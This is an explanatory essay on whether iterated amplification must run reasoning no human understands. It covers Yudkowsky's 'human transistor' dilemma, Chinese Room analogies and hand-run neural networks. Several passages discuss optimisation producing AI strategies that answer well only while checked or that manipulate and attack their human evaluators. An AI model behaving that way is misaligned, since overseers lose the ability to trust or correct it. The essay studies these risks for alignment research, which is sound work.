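# The objection that superhuman amplification must run reasoning no human understands

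## What amplification promises and what the objection says

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to answer questions better than any person can, while still giving people good reason to trust the answers. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what their users want), described it in a series of posts from about 2016. The plan is to build a capable reasoner from many small pieces of human-like reasoning. A person splits a hard question into parts, assistants answer the parts, and a new model learns to reproduce the combined result.

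Critics object that if the combined system outthinks every person in it, it must be running reasoning that none of those people understands. In that case, nobody has better grounds for trusting it than for trusting any other equally powerful AI system.

### A question split and put back together

Suppose a person, whom Christiano calls Hugh, is asked whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. He can't immediately see a proof, but he sees that the claim would follow from three smaller ones: that n³ − n is always even, that it is always a multiple of 3, and that any even multiple of 3 is a multiple of 6. He sends each of these to a separate copy of an assistant. The copy working on evenness splits its claim between two helpers. One rewrites the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), and the other confirms that one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, without being told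 about the number 6. The helpers and copies pass their answers back up, and Hugh checks that they fit together and replies "yes". A user called Vaniver described this pattern of breaking a conjecture into lemmas, and those into further lemmas, in a comment on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018).

In amplification, Hugh answers a question by consulting many copies of an assistant on the sub-questions. This is slow because every answer takes a whole team, so in the next step, distillation, developers train a faster model to reproduce the amplified system's answers. The new model answers the divisibility question alone and immediately. It becomes Hugh's assistant in the next round, and he can then take on questions whose parts are as hard as the whole question was before. A critical post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),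 where H is the human and A[n] is the current assistant. The loop starts from a simple agent, A[0], and a human takes part in every round.

This loop tries to approximate an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH". HCH is an imagined machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult that same machine. Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, forming an unlimited tree of people. Hugh has to make the questions smaller as he passes them down, because if he forwarded his question unchanged, the copies would pass it on forever without working on it. Christiano accepts that if the questions never become simple enough to answer without further consultation, the definition permits several solutions, some of them possibly bad, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

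A user called cousin_it asked Christiano how much such a tree could do if it had ten levels and each person thought for one day and could ask ten sub-questions. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people can pass each other references to material they haven't read, and he added that most people are less optimistic. A full tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or some three million years of labour. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Both remarks are guesses, but they illustrate the dispute well, because the total labour is enormous while each person contributes only a day.

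### Why it was supposed to be safer than training on outcomes

The usual alternative is to define a measure of success and train a model to score well on it, but the measure covers only what somebody thought to include. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, illustrates this with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but testing whether it does only that is much harder. A program that also manipulated the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals would get the same score. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought imitating people offered a real way around the problem, because an exact imitation of a decent person has that person's properties and no others. But he doubted that anyone could build such an exact imitation without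 already having a superintelligence.

Christiano agreed with the doubt but defended his plan on other grounds. In his replies, printed in Yudkowsky's critique, he says that harmful aims come from specific optimisation pressures, such as a search process that rewards whatever scores well. He plans to start with weak agents that are free of these pressures, combine them in ways that add capability without adding the pressures, and repeat. He also wants to check each new model through what he calls informed oversight, in which an overseer smarter than the model gets enough insight into the model's reasoning to tell when an action has a harmful purpose. Amplification is supposed to supply that overseer, since Hugh working with a thousand copies of a model should be smarter than one copy.

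The objection challenges this check because an overseer made up of a thousand collaborators can flag a harmful purpose only if the collaborators together can recognise one. If they merely pass symbols around, the overseer may be very capable and still be unable to judge whether a purpose is harmful.

### How much each participant sees

Christiano's proposal has two versions, and the objection has a different force against each. In high-bandwidth oversight, each participant gets a large input, perhaps a textbook chapter, and between fifteen minutes and a day to work on it. In low-bandwidth oversight, each participant sees only a very small input. The limit given in the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's critique is under 100 bits, roughly the information in twenty random letters.

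A participant in the low-bandwidth version would see the divisibility question only in small pieces. She might receive "Is P even?", where P is a sealed reference to something she hasn't opened. She asks another copy what kind of expression P is and learns that it is a product of Q, R and S. She then asks whether Q and R are neighbouring whole numbers, and continues until she can answer. Christiano considers this method for the sake of security. Some text, such as a clever bad argument or a threat, might turn a well-meaning participant against the task, and she could then pass it to others. If the possible inputs are few and short enough, developers could in principle check every one in advance for this effect.

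Small inputs keep people from using the many skills that work only when they can consider something as a whole. A translator needs the sentence, and a scientist may need the entire hypothesis in mind at once. One comment in the thread under the critique concedes that low-bandwidth oversight has no access to this kind of knowledge, and that amplification would have to rebuild the ability. Small inputs also don't guarantee that the system as a whole behaves well. In Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest with $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, a user called eric_langlois argued that a tree of participants who each see very little can still execute any program encoded in the question. Christiano awarded the argument $3,000. eric_langlois also credits William Saunders with the point that participants who see less may find it harder to notice and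 avoid a hostile input.

The two versions fail differently. A high-bandwidth participant with a day to spare can probably find out what her sub-question is for, but she is easier to corrupt than a low-bandwidth participant, who already functions almost as a component of the system.

### The dilemma

Yudkowsky's version of the objection begins from a conversation in which he pressed Christiano on what a large collection of small aligned agents would look like before any distillation. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another without any view of the whole system. Yudkowsky could not see how such agents could together produce a powerful understanding, except by "running AGI code that they don't understand" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with at least human-level ability across all domains). He compared the arrangement to John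 Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese text without knowing the language. As a test case, he asked how agents who can master no more than algebra in their one day would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

A commenter on the critique turned this into a five-step argument about the problem of uploading a human mind and running it at ten thousand times normal speed. First, however people split the problem, solving it takes the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist. Second, that reasoning has to accumulate new knowledge and draw new inferences from it. Third, it would end up running on a "virtual machine AGI" built out of "human transistors", participants who follow local rules correctly without knowing what the larger computation does. Fourth, nobody knows how to make such a machine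 safe unless they already know how to make thinking in general safe. Fifth, the participants therefore either recognise the danger and leave the problem unsolved, or go ahead and risk catastrophe.

Stripped of the particular examples, the dilemma runs as follows.

1. Each participant has limited time and can take in only a limited amount of material.
2. Superhuman performance on some important tasks requires a body of reasoning larger than any participant can take in, however people split the task.
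3. When a body of reasoning is larger than any participant can take in, the participants carry it out as human transistors.
4. The participants' good intentions can steer only what the participants understand.
5. Therefore amplification either keeps to reasoning that its participants understand, and falls short of superhuman performance, or goes beyond it and becomes an opaque computation: one whose steps people can carry out although nobody can say what the steps represent or aim at.

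The two sides agree on some of this. The limit on time follows from the training method, because (as Yudkowsky reports Christiano's position) developers could not collect enough examples if every participant had to work for a month. Christiano also grants the fourth premise in substance. He "definitely" agrees that aligned agents can together implement unaligned optimisation, and says that in such a case "we're back to square one". Well before the critique, he had described a related tension in *Humans Consulting HCH*, whose text dates from January 2016. A more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests, and he left open whether a prudent person could have both. The first obstacle he listed in *Prize for probable problems* that might make his approach fail was that some important parts of cognition may be too big to learn safely from a human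 and yet impossible to decompose safely.

That leaves the second and third premises. Christiano called the dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

The commenter who set out the five steps holds a narrower view than the steps suggest. Someone asked in reply whether 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each in succession, really could not match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter answered that they plausibly could, because a week is long enough for a newcomer to absorb a summary of earlier progress and still add something. The commenter was worried about shorter stints, and doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match a single scientist with a week, unless they became transistors. Although those ten million stints add up to nearly ten thousand times as much labour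 as the one week, success on this account depends on whether the relevant knowledge ever fits into one head. Whether participants must become "human transistors" therefore depends on how much time each has, and the commenter acknowledges that the ten-minute threshold is a rough intuition.

### Three things "no single human grasps it" can mean

The third premise assumes that because the reasoning is so large, the people who carry it out don't understand it. This is a bigger step than the phrase "no single human grasps it" suggests. The phrase fits at least three different situations.

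(a) The whole may be too large for one person to understand, even though each part and its role are intelligible. As another commenter under the critique points out, a large company's output exceeds what any employee could produce, yet "AGI code that they don't understand" describes its workings poorly. Executives have an overview without the detail, middle managers have some of the detail, and people can find out what a team is for by asking. Similarly, nobody holds all of a ten-thousand-lemma proof in mind, but for every lemma somebody can say what it claims and which later step depends on it.

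Somebody can state the meaning and aim of every step here, so the computation is by definition not opaque. The participants can also put new questions to the tree, including whether any branch serves a purpose that the person at the top would reject, and can split those questions up in the same way as the original task. An intelligible system can still behave badly, and the same commenter thinks that bureaucracies do show unaligned behaviour, though only moderately. But when a company misbehaves, people inside it can find and describe the fault, an ability they would lose according to the dilemma.

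(b) People may be able to carry out each step without understanding its role in the whole. Suppose the participants compute the output of a large neural network by hand. One multiplies 0.37 by −1.2, another adds up a column of such products, and after many more steps they reach a correct prediction. Every step is easy to check, but nobody can say what the 0.37 stands for. Participants could end up in this position unintentionally. A defender of amplification in the same thread considers people who represent a theory of the world through purely mechanical calculation and keep it because it predicts well. He accepts that some of these hypotheses are "opaque", in the sense that people can't break up their internal structure, and that such a theory might contain an optimiser with its own aims. He hopes that a separate inspection would catch it. Unless an inspection succeeds, the computation is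 opaque in the full sense, and the honesty of the people doing the sums does not make it safe.

(c) The reasoning may use concepts that no person could learn. Then even a perfect explanation would not enable the participants to say what the steps represent. This reasoning is also opaque, and the opacity is harder to remove than that of the hand-run neural network, which may have a good explanation that nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky's test case, Hessian-free optimisation, shows only that a concept can take longer to learn than a participant has. People invented it and other people learned it, but an agent with one day and no calculus could not. The claim that some concepts are beyond any person's abilities, given any amount of time, needs separate evidence.

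People can also run reasoning that contains a concept they can't learn. The defender in the thread claims that many short-lived people can together handle anything that can be written down formally, with each one manipulating a small piece. This may well preserve the system's capability, but the participants can't interpret the calculation they are carrying out. The defender acknowledges that this raises the question of how anyone could tell that a theory handled only as formal symbols is just making predictions and not doing something harmful.

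The dilemma is persuasive largely because it treats these situations as the same. Almost any tree that outperforms its members will contain more than one member can hold, so the second premise looks close to obvious on the company-like reading. But the conclusion requires steps that nobody can interpret or concepts that nobody can learn. To establish it, a critic has to name a task on which every decomposition good enough for superhuman performance contains such a step or concept, and a defender has to show a decomposition that contains neither.

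## How people can run a program that none of them understands

An artificial neural network does a very large amount of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a threshold. With a common choice of threshold, the unit passes on its total, or zero if the total is negative. Anyone can do this arithmetic with a pencil, so a tree of people who answer each other's questions can produce whatever output a neural network produces. A network of three units is small enough to work through by hand.

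### Three clerks and a staircase light

A staircase has one light and two switches, one on each floor. A switch counts as 1 when it is up and 0 when it is down. Three clerks, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each follow instructions on a card. Ana multiplies each switch number by 0.5 and adds the results. Ben multiplies each switch number by 2, adds the results and subtracts 2. Chloe multiplies Ana's number by 2 and Ben's number by −1, then adds the results. Each clerk replaces a total below zero with zero before passing it on.

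| First switch | Second switch | Ana passes on | Ben passes on | Chloe passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With both switches up, Ana gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, Ben gets 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and Chloe gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Chloe's number is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise, which is how a staircase light normally works.

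In a tree, the work starts from the other end. The person at the top receives the question "Should the light be on?" and the cards, and asks someone for Chloe's number. That person asks two others for Ana's and Ben's numbers, and those two look up the switch numbers. Only the person at the top is told about the light.

Changing the −1 on Chloe's card to 0 makes her results 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the clerks are now counting the switches that are up. They work as carefully and honestly as before, and none of them can tell from her own card which of the two jobs she is doing. Someone who sees all three cards can work out their purpose in a few minutes by trying the four cases. A network with billions of weights has far too many cases to try.

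### What a large network would cost

A language model with 100 billion weights does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). That is about 200 billion operations. One person working day and night, at ten seconds per operation, would need roughly 63,000 years for one token.

Ought is a research organisation that studies how to split up thinking. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* assumes that each worker has fifteen minutes. A worker could do 90 operations in that time, so producing one token would take about 2.2 billion workers. If the people in cousin_it's ten-level tree spent their 1.1 billion eight-hour days on this emulation, they would produce sixteen tokens, or about a dozen words.

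Even these figures assume that each sum is done only once. In a plain tree, everyone who needs a unit's output asks for it separately, and the same work is repeated for each request. If every layer of the network has a thousand units, each further layer multiplies the number of questions by a thousand. Ought describes the standard solution, which is to save every answer and look it up when the same question comes up again.

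Replacing the people with distilled assistants wouldn't make the scheme practical either. An assistant with 100 billion weights that spent just one token on each operation would do 200 billion times as much arithmetic as the network it was emulating. The emulation matters because it shows that such a scheme is possible. If participants ever run something they don't understand, it will probably be a much smaller program, such as a search procedure or a learning rule.

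### Where the weights come from

Someone who knew about staircase lights could write the three clerks' cards, but nobody can write out 100 billion weights that way. Developers instead train the network, starting from random weights, comparing its outputs with the right answers, and shifting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Clerks could do this too. Suppose the second weight on Chloe's card starts at −0.5. With both switches up, she gets 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the right answer is 0, so the error is 1. A fourth clerk multiplies the error by the number that came in through that weight (2), takes a quarter of the result, and subtracts it from the weight. The new weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, the value that makes the light work. A full training step would adjust the other weights too. This clerk needs the error, the incoming number, the old weight and the rule, but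 doesn't need to know that a light exists.

People can therefore find a program that none of them understands, as well as run one, though no real workforce could do the arithmetic that training requires. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the finished network, so training on two trillion tokens would take nearly 400 quadrillion person-years.

### Any program at all

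The construction also works for programs other than neural networks. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines can run any program that a computer can run. Ought points out that a tree of people can do the same if they can ask sub-questions and pass each other pointers (sealed references to data). The tape becomes a chain of cells, each pointing to its two neighbours. Each person carries out one step and needs to see only the current cell.

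*Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives a recipe that works even in "weak HCH", which is HCH without pointers. The person at the top asks what state the machine is in at a step by which it must have stopped. Anyone asked about step *i* asks for the machine's state, its current symbol, and the symbols on either side at step *i* − 1, then applies the rule table. Anyone asked about a cell further along the tape asks about the same cell one step earlier, allowing for how the machine has moved. Every chain of questions ends at step 0, where the answer is in the original input.

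Each person in this tree handles only a few symbols and a step number, which stays short even when the run is enormous. A run of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needs step numbers of only 302 digits. This recipe lets ideal weak HCH solve every problem in the class EXP, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the length of the input. With pointers, the ideal tree can solve every yes-or-no problem that any program can solve.

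These results show what an ideal tree can compute, but not whether it is safe, because the same procedure can run a program that sorts names or one that looks for ways to deceive its users, and the individual steps look alike in both cases.

The fact that a tree of people can simulate a Turing machine doesn't show that sensible people would work that way. Ought's introductory example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" A person might start by asking for 300 × 5019, knowing exactly how that result will help. A Turing machine would reach the final answer, 1,761,669, through a long series of steps such as "in state 17, on reading a 1, write a 0 and move left". Universality guarantees that a mechanical procedure like this exists for every task a computer can do, but not that an understandable one does. A defender of amplification therefore can't answer the dilemma by pointing out that the tree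 can compute anything.

### The Chinese Room, turned around

The idea of building a computer out of people is much older than this dispute. Alan Turing wrote of a "paper machine", which an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's Chinese Room entry describes as a computer implemented by a human. According to the encyclopedia article *Chinese room*, Anatoly Dneprov in 1961 imagined a stadium full of people translating a language none of them knew, and Lawrence Davis in 1974 imagined a brain built from telephone lines and staffed offices.

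John Searle gave the best-known version in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He matches the characters by shape and copies out others as the rules direct, and Chinese speakers take the results for sensible answers. Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, which he defined in Scientific American (1990) as the claim that thinking is merely the manipulation of formal symbols. The man manipulates all the symbols and still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument's broader conclusion is that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

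The usual objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains it as the view that Searle focuses on the wrong agent, because the man is only part of the system and the candidate for understanding is the whole system. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

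He later adapted the argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of people, each doing the work of a small part of a network. The gym is the staircase network on a larger scale. In *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, the philosopher B. J. Copeland (1993) calls the adapted versions fallacious. The step from "nobody in the gym understands" to "the gym doesn't understand" assumes that a whole lacks whatever its parts lack. Ana, Ben and Chloe's cards are a modest counterexample, since no single card gives the right setting for the light but the three together do.

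Yudkowsky uses the room for a different purpose in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He accepts the systems reply, that the room can understand Chinese although the man doesn't. But he concludes that the person inside is "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders". If the room sends out a slip ordering dinner, the rulebook determined the dish. The same applies to values, and this is the argument for the dilemma's fourth premise, that good intentions can steer only what people understand.

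He also considers giving the workers some discretion to write a different symbol from the one the rules require. He thinks this wouldn't help, because people who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the thoughts that use it serve good or evil ends. Chloe has the same problem. She could pass on a 1 instead of a 0, but she doesn't know whether that would light a dark staircase or do something else. She can therefore spoil the result or stop work, but she can't direct the program towards a result she wants.

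Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether the room understands anything. If Searle is right and nothing in the room understands Chinese, the restaurant still receives the order. The argument requires only a system whose outputs depend on rules with effects the workers can't see.

The argument refutes the general principle that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to agree on this, and asked which narrower assumption amplification relies on instead. A system of workers who don't understand the program they run isn't necessarily dangerous, because their rulebook could contain only harmless instructions.

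### Ignorance and optimisation pressure

Christiano accepts that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but he says misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens". He attributes it to optimisation pressures rather than to a lack of understanding. An optimisation pressure is, roughly, a process that keeps or discards candidates according to how well they score.

People can sort a list of a million names by comparing two at a time, without knowing whose names they are or why anyone wants them in order. Their ignorance is harmless because the procedure selects only for alphabetical order. So participants may also be clumsy without being dangerous. Christiano expects imperfect imitations of people to "mess up all over the place", and wants a design in which their mistakes reduce capability but leave alignment intact.

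In training, however, the clerk who corrected Chloe's weight made whatever change reduced the error. Over billions of weights, the same procedure can preserve any internal strategy that scores well, including one that gives good answers only while somebody is checking. Christiano wants to keep this kind of pressure out, but the tree would apply it by training a network itself, or import its results by running weights from elsewhere. He therefore has no reason to defend emulating a trained network, which is the wrong way to do amplification by his own standard.

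Yudkowsky gives a shorter example. A large tree might run a genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the candidate answers with the best scores, using the participants' approval as the score. He would expect the winning candidates to manipulate the participants, whom he pictures as people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live. In response, Christiano conceded that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation. His reply therefore depends on people adding capability to the tree without such optimisation, and it has yet to be shown that a very capable tree can work this way.

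Christiano offered AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead through possible moves, learns to predict what the search would find, and then searches again with the improved predictions. Yudkowsky points out that a formal score keeps this process on course, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

He contrasts it with a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to produce directly the state the first would reach after 100 rounds, then repeat the process from there. Without an outside score, this process can't get beyond the point where the original network would have stopped improving. Christiano concedes that amplification is limited in the same way, because it does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't find this a strong objection,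 because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each person has only a short time.

One critic in the comments accused Christiano of deluding himself that he had removed the pressure towards misalignment, which exists even between ordinary employers and employees. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove it but had never claimed to have done so. He named three pressures he was still struggling with and said plausible approaches to them exist. He added that a reader could reasonably find no real reason for optimism in what he had written about them.

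One of these is optimisation that the participants carry out on purpose because they have to compete with other AI systems. They may be unable to align the methods they use. A comment in defence of amplification describes how this could happen with problems that people solve through a creative insight nobody can break into steps. A tree can imitate the insight by brute force, generating vast numbers of candidate solutions and keeping the best. The search may then find a candidate that attacks the people or procedures evaluating it.

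Selection also magnifies ordinary mistakes. Suppose that one candidate in 100 million is excellent, and that the evaluators recognise every excellent one but mistake one bad candidate in a million for excellent. Out of a billion candidates, they approve 10 excellent ones and about 1,000 bad ones, so about 99 per cent of what they approve is bad, even though they are honest and almost never wrong. The comment's author hopes for secure evaluation, which people may be able to split into parts even when they can't split the original insight.

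Christiano also worries about "memetic" selection, in which some patterns spread through the tree better than others. If everyone who receives a certain note passes it to two of her helpers, 1,024 people receive it at the tenth step, whether or not it is useful. A more valuable note disappears if people tend to keep it to themselves. Chain letters spread like this even when nobody passing them on means harm. If developers then distil the tree's behaviour, the new assistant may learn to pass on such notes too.

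The remaining risk is the participants' own behaviour. A person may start scheming towards some harmful end, either at random or in response to particular inputs. Even if this happens on only one working day in a million, the tree with 1.1 billion working days contains about 1,100 bad ones. The participants are also copies of one person, so an input that corrupts one of them is likely to corrupt every other copy that sees it. Another commenter worries that assistants might trade favours. Each assistant commands the labour of less advanced assistants, so even a slight desire for her own happiness might tempt her to bargain with it, and such trades could corrupt the whole bureaucracy.

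Understanding is a defence against all three pressures. A participant who knows what her sub-question is for may notice that a proposed solution contains a strange extra part, or that a note has nothing to do with her task. A human transistor can't notice either. Christiano is right that ignorance doesn't create harmful aims by itself, but it leaves participants unable to catch them, so Yudkowsky's comparison still holds wherever one of these pressures is present.

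### How far the company analogy goes

Eli, the commenter who compared amplification to a large company, argues that companies don't behave wildly badly because executives have an overview and small teams have too little power to do much damage. Eli thinks both would hold in Christiano's proposal. The comparison refutes the idea that every organisation with superhuman output is a Chinese Room, but it is weaker as evidence about amplification because the tree differs from a company in ways that affect both reasons.

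One difference is power. In a full ten-level tree where everyone asks ten sub-questions, each of the ten people just below the top directs about 111 million days of work, more than a company with 100,000 employees does in four years. Someone at that level who goes astray is far more dangerous than a small office team that does.

Employees also have years to learn their trade and their company, whereas participants in the tree may have only a day. Yudkowsky is willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, though it might still go wrong in some ways. He isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. So for him, the company analogy works only if participants live long enough to understand what they are doing.

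An overview at the top is not enough either. The executive in the tree that worked the staircase light knew the purpose of the whole but not the purpose of any part, because she sent down requests for numbers and got numbers back. A manager in a well-run company explains to a team what its work is for, and the team reports its results in terms that she can question. Both organisations could have the same chart, so whether a tree resembles a company or a Chinese Room depends on what its people say to one another. Eli accepts that small agents can be organised so that they emulate an unaligned superintelligence without understanding it, and denies only that every arrangement has this result.

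### Moving the problem into the design

If safety depends on what the participants ask each other, it depends on whoever writes their instructions. One commenter complains that amplification is "just passing the alignment buck" to the method for combining many small computations into a large one. His example is a search through possible moves in a game, with one person for each position.

In a chess version, each person asks helpers about the positions one move later and reports the best result for the side to move. The people at the bottom score their positions by counting pieces. If a move wins a queen but allows a checkmate just beyond the last level, the group will recommend it, however honest and kind its members are. As long as they report correctly, the recommendation depends only on the search method and the scoring rule. The commenter's impression is that choosing these well is as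 hard as the ordinary alignment problem, but he doesn't argue for it in detail.

A more sympathetic reader in the same thread sees Christiano's approach in nearly the same way. On this reading, the participants' good will ensures only that none of them is trying to sabotage the answer. The alignment comes from careful thought beforehand about how they should act, and developers could in principle replace them with a lookup table, a fixed list of the right response to every input. This shifts the problem to writing good instructions, which may still be an improvement. People write the instructions for a decomposition in ordinary language, so others can read and criticise them before they are used, which nobody can do with 100 billion weights.

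The complaint is strongest where participants decide nothing, as in the chess search. Someone who chooses her own sub-questions to find out whether a medicine is safe does part of the design herself, and her judgement about what matters affects the result. But she still sees only her part of the work. Ought describes how a tree of such people can fail even though each person does her best with what she can see and nobody takes a step that looks like a mistake. The failure goes unnoticed because nobody sees the whole.

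Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, so that participants can ask questions about the computation itself. They would still have to examine that data in small pieces. Ought warns that this will be difficult, probably for the same reasons that it is hard to solve any complex problem by combining short stretches of thought. If participants could together reason well about large computations, they could use that ability to repair the tree's faults, but those faults may prevent them from reasoning that well.

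## Whether understandable steps can add up to superhuman results

Yudkowsky's test case for the dilemma is Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Participants could clearly run it by acting as human transistors, but he doubted that they could invent it any other way.

### Hessian-free optimisation in plain terms

Training a network means changing its weights until its error is small. The simplest method, gradient descent, calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the error changes as that weight changes. It then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the slope.

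Slopes alone can be a poor guide to how far each weight should move. In a toy network with two weights, x and y, and an error of 50x² + ½y², the slopes are 100x and y, and the error is lowest when both weights are zero. If x starts at 1 and y at 10, the slopes are 100 and 10, so x has the steeper slope even though it is closer to zero. Multiplying each slope by 0.01 to get the step takes x straight to zero but moves y only from 10 to 9.9. Getting y down to 0.1 with this multiplier takes about 460 steps. A multiplier above 0.02 doesn't work, because x then overshoots zero by more each time.

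Measuring curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, solves this. The slope for x changes by 100 for each unit that x moves, and the slope for y changes by 1 for each unit that y moves. Dividing each slope by its curvature gives 100/100 = 1 for x and 10/1 = 10 for y. These are the exact distances to the lowest point, so a single step reaches it.

In a real network, changing one weight also alters the slopes for other weights. A full description of the curvature therefore needs a number for every pair of weights, in a table called the Hessian. For a million weights, the table has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing it out because it needs only the change in the slopes along certain directions, and two nearby slope measurements give a good estimate of that. If both toy weights increase by 0.01, the slopes go from 100 and 10 to 101 and 10.01. Dividing the changes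 by 0.01 gives back the curvatures, 100 and 1. The method makes a series of these measurements, choosing each new direction based on the earlier ones, and combines the results into a good step.

### One day to learn algebra

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines agents that have one day, start it knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the end. He uses Hessian-free optimisation as an example, though he admits it was already out of use, because he wanted an idea with no simple human metaphor. People can picture a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. He sees no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design, and he thinks such a person would be very unlikely to come up with one if it existed. If the agents used it in their designs anyway, he would compare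 them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

An agent who knows algebra could check every calculation in the toy example, since it takes only substitution, subtraction and division. She could also confirm that the shortcut works for other pairs of curvatures. Inventing the shortcut is harder, because she has to realise that the training step never uses the trillion entries one by one. That requires knowing what the table is for and what a pair of slope measurements can provide. A short note could explain both facts to a reader who already understands slopes and curvature, but these agents run out of time at about the point where they would begin calculus.

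A tree of people who had learned calculus at school would find this example much easier. But the challenge remains, because superhuman work may require ideas as far beyond calculus as calculus is beyond arithmetic. If it does, educated participants with one day each would be in the same position as Yudkowsky's agents.

Christiano proposed testing by experiment whether understandable steps can add up to superhuman results. In 2018 he thought that inventing new algorithms was far beyond existing machine learning, so he suggested looking for other tasks, including some that seemed harder to him. He predicted fair demonstrations within a year or two.

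### How long a newcomer needs

Christiano also wrote the comments beneath the critique that defend amplification, including the question about 100,000 scientists with a week each. The commenter who made the five-step argument conceded that those scientists could plausibly match one scientist with a year.

Christiano expected this because scientific work has many parts. For the problem of uploading a human mind, different people can consider different approaches. Judging one approach means checking it against many constraints and building models of the relevant phenomena. A model involves competing hypotheses, and each hypothesis has to fit many separate observations. He accepted that splitting the work this way wastes some effort. He could also imagine exceptions, such as problems that need unusual creativity or concepts that people handle intuitively, and cases where each participant sees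 less than 100 bits.

The commenter agreed with this account of scientific work but was more sceptical about replacing the 100,000 with a trillion scientists who had ten minutes each, and even more sceptical about using any number of scientists who had two minutes each.

More labour might achieve less if each person has too little time to catch up. Suppose N people each work for a time T and need a time *a* to absorb what others have found. Together they do N × (T − *a*) of new work if T is longer than *a*, and none otherwise. The commenter guessed that a newcomer with a week would spend a day or two catching up. If it takes two days, 100,000 scientists with a week each still contribute 500,000 days of new work, or nearly 1,400 years. But if the summary takes eleven minutes to read, a trillion people with ten minutes each contribute nothing.

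The commenter compared the participants to alchemists, who could pass on what they had learned but had to fit both learning and new discoveries into one lifetime. The comparison has some force, but *a* isn't fixed. It grows as knowledge accumulates and shrinks when somebody writes a better textbook or finds a way for newcomers to skip most of the field.

In reply, Christiano proposed dividing the knowledge as well as the work, so that nobody has to absorb all of it. Participants would pass around a reference to "the theory that satisfies both A and B", while one person handled A and another handled B. Suppose a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 (condition A) and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 (condition B). Someone who wants to know whether the number is even can ask the person handling B for candidates (3, 8 and 13), then ask the person handling A which of them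 qualifies. Only 8 does, so the number is even, and neither person has seen the other's condition.

This works because only a few candidates meet both conditions. But a scientific theory may have thousands of parts that constrain one another, and the participants then have to know which parts to bring together. Christiano asked the commenter which operations a single scientist can perform on knowledge in her head that a group can't perform on knowledge spread across its members.

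### Problems with a large shared state

Another commenter on the critique answered that many searches have "wide" state, because the searcher has to remember where she is, where she has been and what she has concluded about where to go next. In some cases the state is compact. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as finding a factory's most profitable mix of products, keeps everything in one table of numbers, so a different worker could do each step if she received the table.

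The commenter expects creative science and engineering to be harder to hand over. A scientist might spend a week digesting everything done so far and then leave, and her successor would spend the next week the same way. The commenter adds that when the state of the work is compact, people usually understand the whole procedure well enough not to worry about hidden aims. If so, developers will learn little from the tasks that are easiest to split about the ones that worry them.

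An engineer in a later discussion described similar trouble in design teams. Ten people can design a better device than one, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until they share much of the same understanding of the job. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may go away once someone works out what the customer really needs. The engineer expected a project to collapse if 100 people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth of the time.

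In a game search, too, what a player notices while studying one move may change how she should judge a completely different one. The people in a tree report only to the person who asked them, so the commenter thought using such an insight would require links between branches. Christiano replied that a participant in one branch can rerun another whole branch as a sub-question.

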